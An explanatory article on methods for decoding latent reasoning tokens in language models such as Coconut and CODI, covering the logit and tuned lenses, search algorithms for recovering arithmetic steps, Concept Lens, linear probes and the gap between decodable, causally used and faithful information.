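# Decoding latent reasoning: recovering what a language or vision-language model computes in its hidden steps

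## What is a latent reasoning state, and what would it mean to decode one?

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries out in vectors of numbers instead of written words. Decoding translates these vectors into something people can read. Depending on the method, the result is a short list of words, a single number or category, or whole sentences. Decoding a vector doesn't by itself show how the model reached its answer, because the vector can hold readable information that had no part in producing it.

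### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they do this. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is called a hidden state, or activation. Each layer includes attention, which lets a position draw on the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones. The individual numbers in a hidden state usually do not correspond to anything a person would recognise, as the survey *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

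At the top of the stack sits the output layer, which turns numbers back into words. In the notation of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the final-layer hidden state at position t is hₜ, and the model's prediction for the next token is

softmax(W hₜ)

W is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by hₜ gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs through all its layers again, in what is called a forward pass, to get the next token. Later positions can still attend to the lower-layer states at position t, but the final-layer vector is not passed on. The next pass takes only the embedding of the chosen token as its new input.

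A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute in a single forward pass. The usual remedy is explicit chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate results as text that then becomes part of its input. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down one's working in a hard maths problem. Chain of thought allows more computation but requires one forward pass per written token, and Hao and colleagues argue that most of those tokens serve fluency and contribute little to the reasoning. The written steps may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. Earlier studies that Hao and colleagues review found models that wrote out one chain of reasoning but reached the answer by another.

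### Where hidden steps occur

Latent reasoning, in its oldest sense, is the reasoning a model does between its layers during one ordinary forward pass. For example, a model asked for the head of state of the country where the Colosseum stands may arrive at Italy in its middle layers without ever writing the word. Researchers have recovered such intermediate answers from the hidden states of models that weren't trained to reason silently.

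A hidden step can also have its own position in the sequence, as a latent token, which is a continuous vector that takes the place of a written reasoning token. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) defines latent reasoning as a process in which the latent state from one iteration becomes the input to the next and the model returns to text only for the answer.

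Latent reasoning can also happen in repeated layers. A recurrent-depth model applies the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. OpenAI's Astra uses this design, according to press reports discussed in Kahn (2026), *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, call such models depth-based and those with latent tokens width-based. The practical difference is that a latent token stays in the sequence, where every later position can attend to it.

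### How Coconut and CODI work

Much of the research on decoding latent tokens uses two systems, Coconut and CODI. Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), and Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) followed with CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation). Each is built by retraining an existing language model.

At run time the two are nearly identical. The question goes in, followed by a special marker that opens the latent stretch. The model runs a forward pass, and its final-layer state at the marker's position becomes the first latent token: the vector skips the output layer and goes straight back to the bottom of the stack as the input for the next position. The next pass yields another vector, which becomes the following input, and so on for a fixed number of rounds, usually six. If the marker stands at position i, the input at a later position t in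 the latent stretch is

e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁

with ordinary token embeddings e(x) up to the marker and hidden states after it. A closing marker ends the stretch, and the model writes its answer as text. CODI adds one component, a small two-layer network that transforms each state before it goes back in. The network matters little for accuracy: without it, Shen and colleagues measured 42.5% on arithmetic instead of 43.7%.

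The model outputs no words during its latent steps. Hao and colleagues leave the next-token prediction undefined there because they do not intend latent tokens to map back to language. An observer can still compute softmax(W hₜ) at these steps, which is the simplest way to decode a latent token.

The two systems differ in how they learn. Coconut begins with written solutions and removes them a step at a time. Take a word problem in which someone needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The model first trains on all three. At the next stage two latent tokens take the place of the first equation, and the model learns to continue from them with the second. Then four latent tokens stand in for the first two equations, and finally six for all three. A further stage deletes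 whatever text remains in longer solutions. (On the logic tasks, Hao and colleagues use one latent token per step and six stages.)

The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a latent token has no target of its own. It is trained to make the rest of the solution easier to predict, not to encode the equation it replaced. When Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual schedule and trained on the last stage from the start, arithmetic accuracy fell from 34.1% to 14.4%, slightly below that of a model that answers without intermediate steps.

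CODI drops the schedule and trains one model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the model learns to write out the steps and then the answer. In the student task, it gets the same question, produces six latent tokens and learns to write only the answer. A third loss term penalises the absolute difference between the two runs' hidden states at every layer, but only at the colon in "The answer is:", and it adjusts only the student's side. By that point the teacher's state has drawn on all the written steps through attention, so matching it passes their combined effect to the student without directly constraining what each latent token contains.

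When Shen and colleagues removed this alignment, accuracy dropped from 43.7% to 24.5%. They also leave the last written step out of the teacher's text, because the state at the colon could otherwise copy the result from it. With that step left in, accuracy was 31.7%.

### The test problems

The crossword problem comes from GSM8K-Aug, the standard arithmetic dataset. Its makers used GPT-4 to expand GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, to about 385,000 training examples. Most of this work uses a version that reduces each solution to bare equations.

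PrOntoQA and ProsQA test whether a model can follow chains of categories with nonsense names, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A PrOntoQA item might state that Max is a vumpus, every vumpus is a brimpus, brimpuses are grimpuses, grimpuses are shumpuses, shumpuses are numpuses, and numpuses are not wooden, with many irrelevant statements mixed in. The model has to judge whether "Max is not wooden" is true. In a ProsQA item, Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus, and every wumpus is a zhorpus, so the right answer is that Tom is a zhorpus. Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA with more dead-end branches than PrOntoQA to make finding the right path harder.

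Dilgren and Wiegreffe replicated both systems on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and compared them with a version that writes out its reasoning steps and one that answers immediately. For CODI on arithmetic, they used the model that Shen and colleagues released.

| Accuracy, GPT-2 Small | GSM8K-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.8% | 87.9% | 76.0% |
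| Written reasoning | 41.6% | 99.3% | 74.2% |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 95.1% | 81.6% |

On arithmetic, CODI matches written reasoning with about 12 tokens per problem instead of 31, and Coconut scores between the written and answer-only versions. Coconut's strong result on ProsQA is hard to interpret because the models were trained differently. The answer-only model was not trained on the written solutions that Coconut learned from, and Coconut trained for 50 passes over the data, compared with 25 for the model that writes its steps. A latent reasoning model could score well even if its latent tokens contribute very little.

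On arithmetic, CODI also matches written reasoning less closely when the model is larger. With Llama-3.2-1B, Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured accuracies of 59.4% for written reasoning, 56.0% for CODI and 35.7% for Coconut. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes versions of CODI and Coconut built on a somewhat larger model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct. All of these models are very small compared with current commercial ones.

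### Decodable, causally used, faithful

Suppose someone decodes a latent token from the crossword problem and gets the number 30. The conclusion that the model computed 10 × 3 and then used the result to reach its answer combines three claims that papers often fail to separate.

Information is decodable from a hidden state if some method can recover it, such as a formula, a trained classifier or another language model. A state is causally used if changing it changes the model's output. A decoded account is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer and would have been different if that computation had been different.

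In this invented example, a state can be decoded but the model doesn't use it. A shop has 4 full boxes of 6 pens and 5 loose pens, and a latent reasoning model correctly answers 29. Suppose the model reached this answer while processing the question, before its latent tokens began, by treating the loose pens as a fifth box with one missing and computing 30 − 1 = 29. A researcher then decodes 24 from one of the latent tokens. Replacing that token with the corresponding one from a problem about 7 boxes, where the token encodes 42, leaves the answer at 29, so the model doesn't use the 24. The natural account of the model's reasoning would be the textbook solution, 4 × 6 = 24 and then 24 + 5 = 29. That arithmetic is correct, but the account is unfaithful because the model reached its answer another way.

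The swap in that example is called activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. Other names for it include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". They rerun the Colosseum prompt with one hidden state copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state carried enough information to change the answer. Ablation is a blunter test that removes a hidden state, or replaces it with an uninformative one, to see whether the output changes. With patching, researchers can predict a specific change. If the pen-counting model had used its 24,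 replacing it with 42 should have changed the answer to 47.

Real models show the same split. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes and examined the hidden states at the image patches that contained a shape. In the final layers, a simple classifier could recover the total count from those states with over 90% accuracy, but patching them did not change the model's prediction. In the middle layers, classifiers recovered the count poorly, yet copying a state from a two-object image into a one-object image could flip the prediction from one to two. These results come from 20 image pairs and a single small model, so they show that a model can ignore decodable information or use information that is hard to decode, but not how often either happens.

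*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested the language model OLMo-2-1B on sequences generated by a random process with hidden conditions. A linear readout of the model's states accurately recovered the ideal running estimate of the current condition, but interventions on that estimate failed entirely, even when they replaced the full hidden state.

Intervention results also need careful interpretation. If ablating a state changes nothing, the model may still have relied on it in the intact run, because networks often contain several circuits that compute the same thing. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) raises this point about latent tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role, because an intervention can establish that a component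 matters without establishing what it computes. Later parts of a network can also partly compensate for a removed component, so the measured effect combines the component's contribution with that compensation.

Faithfulness is the most demanding requirement. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. It argues that faithfulness should be judged separately from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. The textbook account of the pens is highly plausible, but that doesn't show it is faithful. The paper also argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a single counterexample can disqualify almost any method and a perfectly faithful one is nearly unattainable. For latent tokens, this suggests measuring, across many problems,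 how often a decoded account changes when the computation does.

Agreement with the correct solution cannot replace such a check. Researchers often score a decoder against a gold trace, the list of correct steps for a problem, but a match shows only that those steps can be decoded. Dilgren and Wiegreffe find gold traces in the latent tokens behind most correct arithmetic answers, but they describe this evidence as correlational and do not claim that the model used those steps.

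## What can be read by projecting a latent token onto the model's vocabulary?

Vocabulary projection passes a hidden state through the model's output layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens in order. It needs no training, and researchers have used it to find most of the arithmetic steps they report in Coconut and CODI. The list contains only single tokens, so someone still has to work out which ones belong to a calculation.

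### The logit lens

The simplest form of vocabulary projection, the logit lens, dates from 2020, when a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described it in *interpreting GPT*. Logits are the token scores that go into softmax. For a hidden state h from any layer, the lens computes

softmax(W · LN(h))

W is again the output matrix, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before W multiplies it. A model normally applies these operations only to its final-layer state, but the lens also applies them to earlier states.

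The blog post applied this to a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, or words that were merely the right part of speech. Sensible guesses began to appear somewhere in the middle layers, and later layers refined them. For instance, after the words "GPT-3, an", some layers favoured "enormous" or "massive", but the model's final prediction was the first piece of "autoregressive".

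Nobody trained those middle layers to be readable. The lens can work on them because each layer adds something to the vector it receives instead of replacing it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

The final state is therefore hₗ plus the contributions of all the later layers, and the logit lens sets those contributions to zero. This gives a reasonable picture if the later layers make small adjustments and use the same coordinates throughout. According to *interpreting GPT*, two features of the models encourage this. The additive design makes it easy for a layer to keep the same coordinates, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither feature guarantees it, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, and the lens would then return gibberish.

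In Coconut and CODI, a latent token is already a final-layer state, so projecting it onto the vocabulary skips no layers. The model feeds this state back to itself and never prints it, but the state can still resemble a word. This is partly because both systems start from text models, whose final-layer states already point towards likely next tokens, and nothing in the later training pushes them away from this. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and output vectors into token scores. A Coconut latent token that scores highly for "30" therefore partly resembles the input the model would have received if it had written "30", which probably makes it an easy way to carry a number forward. This second argument is weaker for CODI, where a small network transforms each state before it goes back in.

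The lens can also miss information that a state contains. In one of the blog post's examples, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks low under the lens until the last few layers. Earlier layers must have kept enough information to copy such a rare word, but in a form that the lens does not decode.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens works poorly on several later models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for two, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input word in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some words over others. They measured this bias by comparing the average probability that the lens and the model gave to each token, and at most layers the gap was 4 to 5 bits. By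 the same measure, the gap between the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, is only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues attribute these failures to two things that the logit lens ignores. Later layers may add a contribution that isn't zero on average, and the coordinates that a model uses drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix Aₗ and adds a vector bₗ:

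softmax(W · LN(Aₗh + bₗ))

Each layer has its own A and b. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts these to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's output and the model's final prediction at the same position. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and with much less bias. The directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

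The tuned lens is trained to predict the final layer's output, which is a drawback for studying latent reasoning because this training doesn't reward it for revealing intermediate results that the final layer discards. At the final layer, there is nothing to correct, so the tuned lens and the logit lens give the same reading. At a latent position, the tuned lens can therefore add information only in earlier layers.

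### First readings of CODI

Shen and colleagues projected CODI's latent tokens onto the vocabulary when they introduced the system. In one of their examples, 13 of a school's 82 teachers are sick and 9 substitutes come in, so the solution is 82 − 13 = 69, then 69 + 9 = 78. The latents are numbered from 0, starting with the state at the opening marker. The top-ranked token is 69 at latents 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a hyphen at latents 1, 3 and 5. At latent 0, the tokens the model attends to most strongly include 82 and 13, the numbers it has to subtract. When it writes the answer, it attends to the 9 and to a latent token that decodes to 69.

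To check whether such cases are typical, Shen and colleagues took all the problems that CODI answered correctly and looked for the reference intermediate results among the top five tokens. They found matches in 97.1% of problems with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. They suggest that the meaningless tokens in between may be transitional states, if the model needs more than one pass to finish a calculation.

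A CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B gives similar readings. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,000 prompts made from 20 templates. In one prompt, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and each current member then recruits 2 more people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens shows 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. Most other tokens have very low probabilities and are hard to interpret. The final answer, 24, never appears. Cywinski and colleagues attribute this to CODI's training solutions, which leave out the last step.

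The intermediate values have high probabilities even when the model's final answer is wrong, so decoding 8 and 16 correctly does not indicate that the model will reach 24.

Cywinski and colleagues also used activation patching to check whether the model uses these values. They replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems. Accuracy did not change when those problems had the same intermediate values, but it dropped noticeably when the values were different. Patching therefore provides causal evidence, which the logit lens alone could not, that the values matter for this model and these templates.

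Informal experiments with a tuned lens on the same kind of CODI model gave less clear results. On the recruitment problem, a tuned lens trained on ordinary text produced an apparent but incorrect final answer (10 instead of 24) at latents 1, 3 and 5, where the logit lens shows none. On a second problem, whose answer is 360, it produced 720 and 350 at the first two latents. The position of such near misses varied across problems. A tuned lens trained on CODI's own latent states did worse and mostly reproduced the final layer, as expected from its training target. These experiments do not establish that a tuned lens can recover answers that the logit lens misses.

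### The crossword problem, token by token

In Coconut, the final answer appears in the latent positions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe show the readings for Coconut on GPT-2 Small as it correctly solves the crossword and sudoku problem (10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70). The table lists the top token at each position and some of the others in the top ten.

| Position | Top token | Also in the top ten |
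|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 | answer marker | 3, 10, 30 |
| Latent 1 | 30 | 20, 300 |
| Latent 2 | end-of-text marker | whereas, plus |
| Latent 3 | answer marker | 5, 8, 20 |
| Latent 4 | 40 | 44, 4 |
| Latent 5 | answer marker | 30, 332 |
| Latent 6 | 70 | 74, 370 |

The answer marker is the symbol before the answer in Coconut's training text. Latent 6 is the state at the last latent position. The model computes it but does not feed it back, because the closing marker comes next.

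A reader who already knows the solution can easily find its steps in the projected tokens. The operands 3 and 10 appear at latent 0, and their product, 30, appears at latent 1. The operands 5 and 8 appear at latent 3, and their product, 40, appears at latent 4. The sum of the two products, 70, appears at latent 6.

Without the solution, the same lists would be much harder to interpret. They also contain 20, 44, 300 and 332, none of which belongs to the calculation. No multiplication sign appears among the tokens shown, and the only hint of addition is the word "plus" at latent 2, two positions before the model has computed 40. With this many numbers, a determined reader could find support for several different calculations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote two algorithms to replace the reader's judgement, one for when the solution is known and one for when it isn't. They ran both only on arithmetic,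 because an early-stopping test had shown that the models hardly ever need their latent tokens on PrOntoQA and ProsQA.

### Searching for a known solution

The first algorithm, backtracking, works backwards through a gold trace. It checks that the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the position where the model writes its answer. It then looks for the operands of the last step at earlier positions, then for the operands of the steps that produced those, and so on. Each operand must come before its result. The search succeeds only if it finds every step.

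In the crossword problem, the search starts from 70 and looks for 30 and 40. It finds 40 at latent 4, with 5 and 8 at latent 3. It finds 30 at latent 1, with 3 and 10 at latent 0.

Across 1,194 test problems, how often the search succeeds depends heavily on what it accepts. For Coconut on GPT-2, the search finds the original gold trace in 54% of correctly answered problems. A companion dataset supplies up to ten alternative solutions per problem, and accepting any of these as well raises the rate to 65%. The rate rises to 93% if the search can also take operands from the question instead of having to find them in a latent token.

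That last allowance makes even more difference for the other three models, Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B and CODI on both GPT-2 and Llama. The search succeeds on 65% to 71% of correct answers with it but only 8% to 17% without it, because these models' latent tokens generally show intermediate results but not the numbers that went into them. The higher rates therefore mostly mean that the right results appear in a workable order, and the search infers which numbers from the question produced them.

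A search through ten tokens at each of several positions might succeed by chance. To measure this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched instead for five solutions of the same length taken from other problems. At least one of the five turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with question numbers allowed, so the lists are not long enough to contain just any solution. But this baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a solution from another problem mostly uses numbers that don't occur in the question, and allowing question numbers therefore helps it much less than it helps the real solution. A harder comparison would use incorrect solutions built from the question's own numbers.

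The search still finds a gold trace for 24% to 36% of problems answered incorrectly. In one such problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The right answer is 100 − 40 = 60, but Coconut answers 140. Its latent tokens include 40, then 100, and 60 ranks sixth at the answer position, so the search counts the gold trace as present even though the incorrect sum, 140, ranks higher throughout.

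Part of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from how the search works. It first checks whether the correct answer is in the top ten at the answer position. Correctly answered problems always pass this check, but about half of the wrongly answered ones fail it, and for those the search stops before examining any latent token.

Longer solutions are harder to find. With question numbers allowed, the rate for Coconut on GPT-2 falls from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, it falls from 85% to 20%.

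Some of the failures come from the method rather than the model. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The gold trace computes 36, 36 + 40 = 76, 46, and 76 + 46 = 122. Coconut's latent tokens give 36, 46 and 122 but never 76, most likely because the model adds all three numbers in one step. In another problem, the gold trace writes 30% as 30/100, while the latent token shows just 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their success rates are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. That is plausible for the share of problems in which the latent tokens contain a valid solution. It doesn't follow for the share in which the model used that solution, because the search accepts any matching arrangement of numbers, even if they were unrelated in the model's computation.

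### Building a solution from scratch

The second algorithm, forward chaining, doesn't need a gold trace. It assumes that the highest-ranking whole number at each latent position is the result of a step. It then lists every calculation that would give that result from two or three operands, drawn from numbers in the question, earlier results and other numbers decoded nearby. Since the operator is rarely visible, it tries all four.

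This usually leaves several candidates, so the algorithm tests them by editing the question. If a latent token contains the result of 22 − 5, then changing 22 to 23 should change the decoded number from 17 to 18. The algorithm runs three such tests on each candidate. It then works backwards from the model's answer and links the steps that pass into a full solution.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example from CODI on Llama. In a word problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has won 5 fewer. The number of medals ever awarded is ten times their combined total, and the model correctly answers 390. When latent 2 is projected onto the vocabulary, the top number is 17, which either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10 would explain.

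| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The simple subtraction explains all three results. It also passed its official third test, which changed 22 to 21. The alternative is right only in the first row, where both candidates make the same prediction. The remaining steps, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, pass three and two tests respectively.

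The example also shows why the pass mark matters, since the spurious calculation would also count as verified if one success out of three were enough. For Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining finds a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step must pass one test, 84% when it must pass two and 67% when it must pass all three. Requiring all three gives the best evidence that the steps are right, but it also rejects some genuine steps, because an edited question can lead the model to make an arithmetic slip or take a different route.

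Verified solutions are much rarer when a model answers incorrectly than when it answers correctly, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that in these cases the model skips a step and so is more likely to miscalculate. If the pattern held more widely, the absence of a readable solution could be a sign that an answer is unreliable.

All of these figures come from 460 of the 1,319 problems in the test set. The rest have numbers that repeat or take more than one token. A repeated number would make it unclear which occurrence to edit.

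Forward chaining is a stronger test than backtracking because its predictions can fail. If the decoded number changes from 17 to 16 when the question changes, that is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But editing the question instead of the latent token changes all the computation that follows, including any other way the model might reach its answer. The test therefore shows that the latent token tracks the result of 22 − 5, but not whether the model then uses the token to get that result.

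### Why the success rates are high

Coconut and CODI both train the model on the kind of solution that the algorithms look for. Neither method sets a target for the latent tokens themselves, but both encourage the model to keep computing the same intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their findings may be an artefact of this training. They warn that vocabulary projection could fail on models with weaker ties to written language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Cywinski and colleagues raise the same concern about models trained purely by reinforcement learning, without written solutions to imitate.

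Readability can vary a lot between models that share a training method. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-1B lowers the rate of verified solutions by up to 49 percentage points with Coconut, but changes it by at most 8 points with CODI. Model size may not be the cause of Coconut's drop, because the training schedule also changed. The GPT-2 version received two latent tokens for each equation removed during training, while the Llama version received only one. With half as many latent tokens per equation, the model may be less likely to keep operands and results in separate, readable places.

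### What a list of tokens leaves out

A vocabulary projection can only show single tokens that have their own row in W. The number 35649 may take several tokens, and Shen and colleagues note that their readings show only the first. To work around this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's backtracking search lets the first non-zero whole-number token represent the entire number, so a 5 counts as 0.5. This lets the search continue but makes false matches more likely.

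Operators are mostly missing too. Shen and colleagues saw symbols such as × and − between the results in some CODI examples, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found them. Without operators, the operation is still fairly clear from a list containing 5, 8 and 40, but not from one containing 2 and 4, since 4 could be 2 + 2 or 2 × 2.

A short list of top tokens may also miss much of the distribution. For three of the four models, the top ten tokens hold at least 90% of the probability on the median problem. For the fourth, CODI on Llama, it takes the top 5,000 tokens to reach 90%.

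An experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that CODI's latent tokens contain more than the numbers people read from them. The researchers trained GPT-2 to write out, as ordinary text, only the intermediate results they had decoded from CODI. This model reached 34.0% accuracy, or 35.7% when the text also included operators, while CODI reached 43.7%. Some of the difference could come from training, however, because CODI also learned from full written solutions and the text-only model did not.

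### Reading concepts longer than one token

The single-token limit is a bigger problem outside arithmetic, because many of the ideas a model might use on the way to an answer have names of two or more words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and a model presumably has to think of a black hole to reach it. At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a token-level lens ranks "black" eighth, but "black" could equally well be the start of "black coffee". Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" wouldn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would have the same average.

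In the first of its two stages, Concept Lens takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete each one into a full concept, with the original prompt as context. For example, "black" might become "black hole". The existing lens is usually the J-lens, which reads a hidden state by its average effect on later final-layer states, or the R-lens, a variant that works better on early layers.

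The second stage checks each candidate against the hidden state. The model reads a short text that asks it to remember the concept C and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The concept is the only part of this text that varies, so any trace of it in the sentence about Paris should be specific to C. The method collects the hidden states hₜ at positions t in that sentence, subtracts the usual state μₜ at each position and takes a weighted average:

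v(C) = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ − μₜ)

The weights αₜ are calibrated on single-token words and sum to one. Concept Lens then maps v(C) and the inspected hidden state through the lens, measures how closely their directions match, and ranks the concept alongside ordinary vocabulary tokens. The match score does not depend on how likely the model was to suggest the concept. This matters because the model could easily suggest "black hole" from the prompt alone.

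Gong and colleagues tested the second stage on words that are normally one token, such as "airport", by splitting each into two tokens. The vector built from those tokens matched the original word more closely than any of 499 other words in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases.

They then ran the full method on 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The unstated concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for an older approach that chooses from a fixed list of 38,400 concepts. A prompt counts as a success if the concept reaches the top ten at any layer within a range of middle layers, so reading one layer chosen in advance would succeed less often. Most failures happen because the first stage never proposes the right concept. When the researchers added it to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80.2%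 to 98.8% of prompts.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the model's answers. They paired prompts that ask the same thing about different concepts, then replaced one concept's vector in the hidden state with the other's. Depending on the model and lens, the other prompt's answer entered the top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random vectors of the same size. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, the original answer dropped out of the top ten as well.

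The method can pick up differences that don't appear in the final answer. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a puzzle about ages, one of them contradictory, and it answered both with "Noor is the youngest". Concept Lens ranked "youngest person" highly for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory one.

These tests used ordinary text models, in which the hidden steps take place between layers. Coconut and CODI pose a further difficulty because the first stage relies on the model to complete a concept in words, and a small model retrained on equations may do this poorly. Even for the larger models, there is no independent record of what a hidden state contains. A prompt about event horizons should lead the model to represent the concept of a black hole, but Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it may reach the answer without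 doing so. Some apparent misses could therefore be correct readings.

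## What can a linear probe find in hidden steps, and when does it mislead?

Researchers can train a linear probe to look for anything they can label, such as the running total in a calculation or whether a step will help the model answer correctly, while vocabulary projection is limited to single tokens. On small artificial tasks, probes have recovered intermediate results from latent tokens almost perfectly. But because the probe is trained, a high score may partly reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the model computed.

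### How a probe works

For a hidden state h, a linear probe that chooses between several classes computes

softmax(Ah + b)

A is a matrix with one row per class, and b is a vector of offsets. This resembles vocabulary projection, but each row stands for a class the researcher chose, and training determines the row's values. To predict a continuous quantity, the probe leaves out the softmax and outputs a number.

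Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a latent token contains the first result of a two-step calculation. They run the model on several thousand problems, save the hidden state at one layer and position for each, and label it with the correct first result. They fit the probe's parameters A and b to most of these examples, without changing the model, and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the probe can recover the result.

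High accuracy on the held-out examples means a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state is enough to pick out the result, at least on similar problems. Low accuracy is less conclusive, because the state may contain the result in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

A high score can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may do some of the computation itself. If a latent token stores 10 and 3 separately, a large neural network trained on such states could learn to multiply them and output 30, even if the model never did. A linear probe can compute much less, which is the main reason to prefer one. Second, the model may not use the information the probe finds, as with the 24 in the pens example.

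### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these random tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

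| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest can also memorise most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because words are easier to identify from the first layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still uses the same definition of selectivity.

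*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. A probe therefore does best on the control task by memorising each word's tag and guessing for unfamiliar words. A probe with a low control score is bad at memorising but could still be good at learning a rule. This matters for latent reasoning, where the worry is that the probe itself learns to finish the arithmetic. Latent tokens also have no fixed vocabulary to which researchers could assign random labels, so they need a different control.

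### Removing the information

Selectivity doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Activation patching can test that by replacing the whole state. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) introduced another test, which tries to remove only the property of interest.

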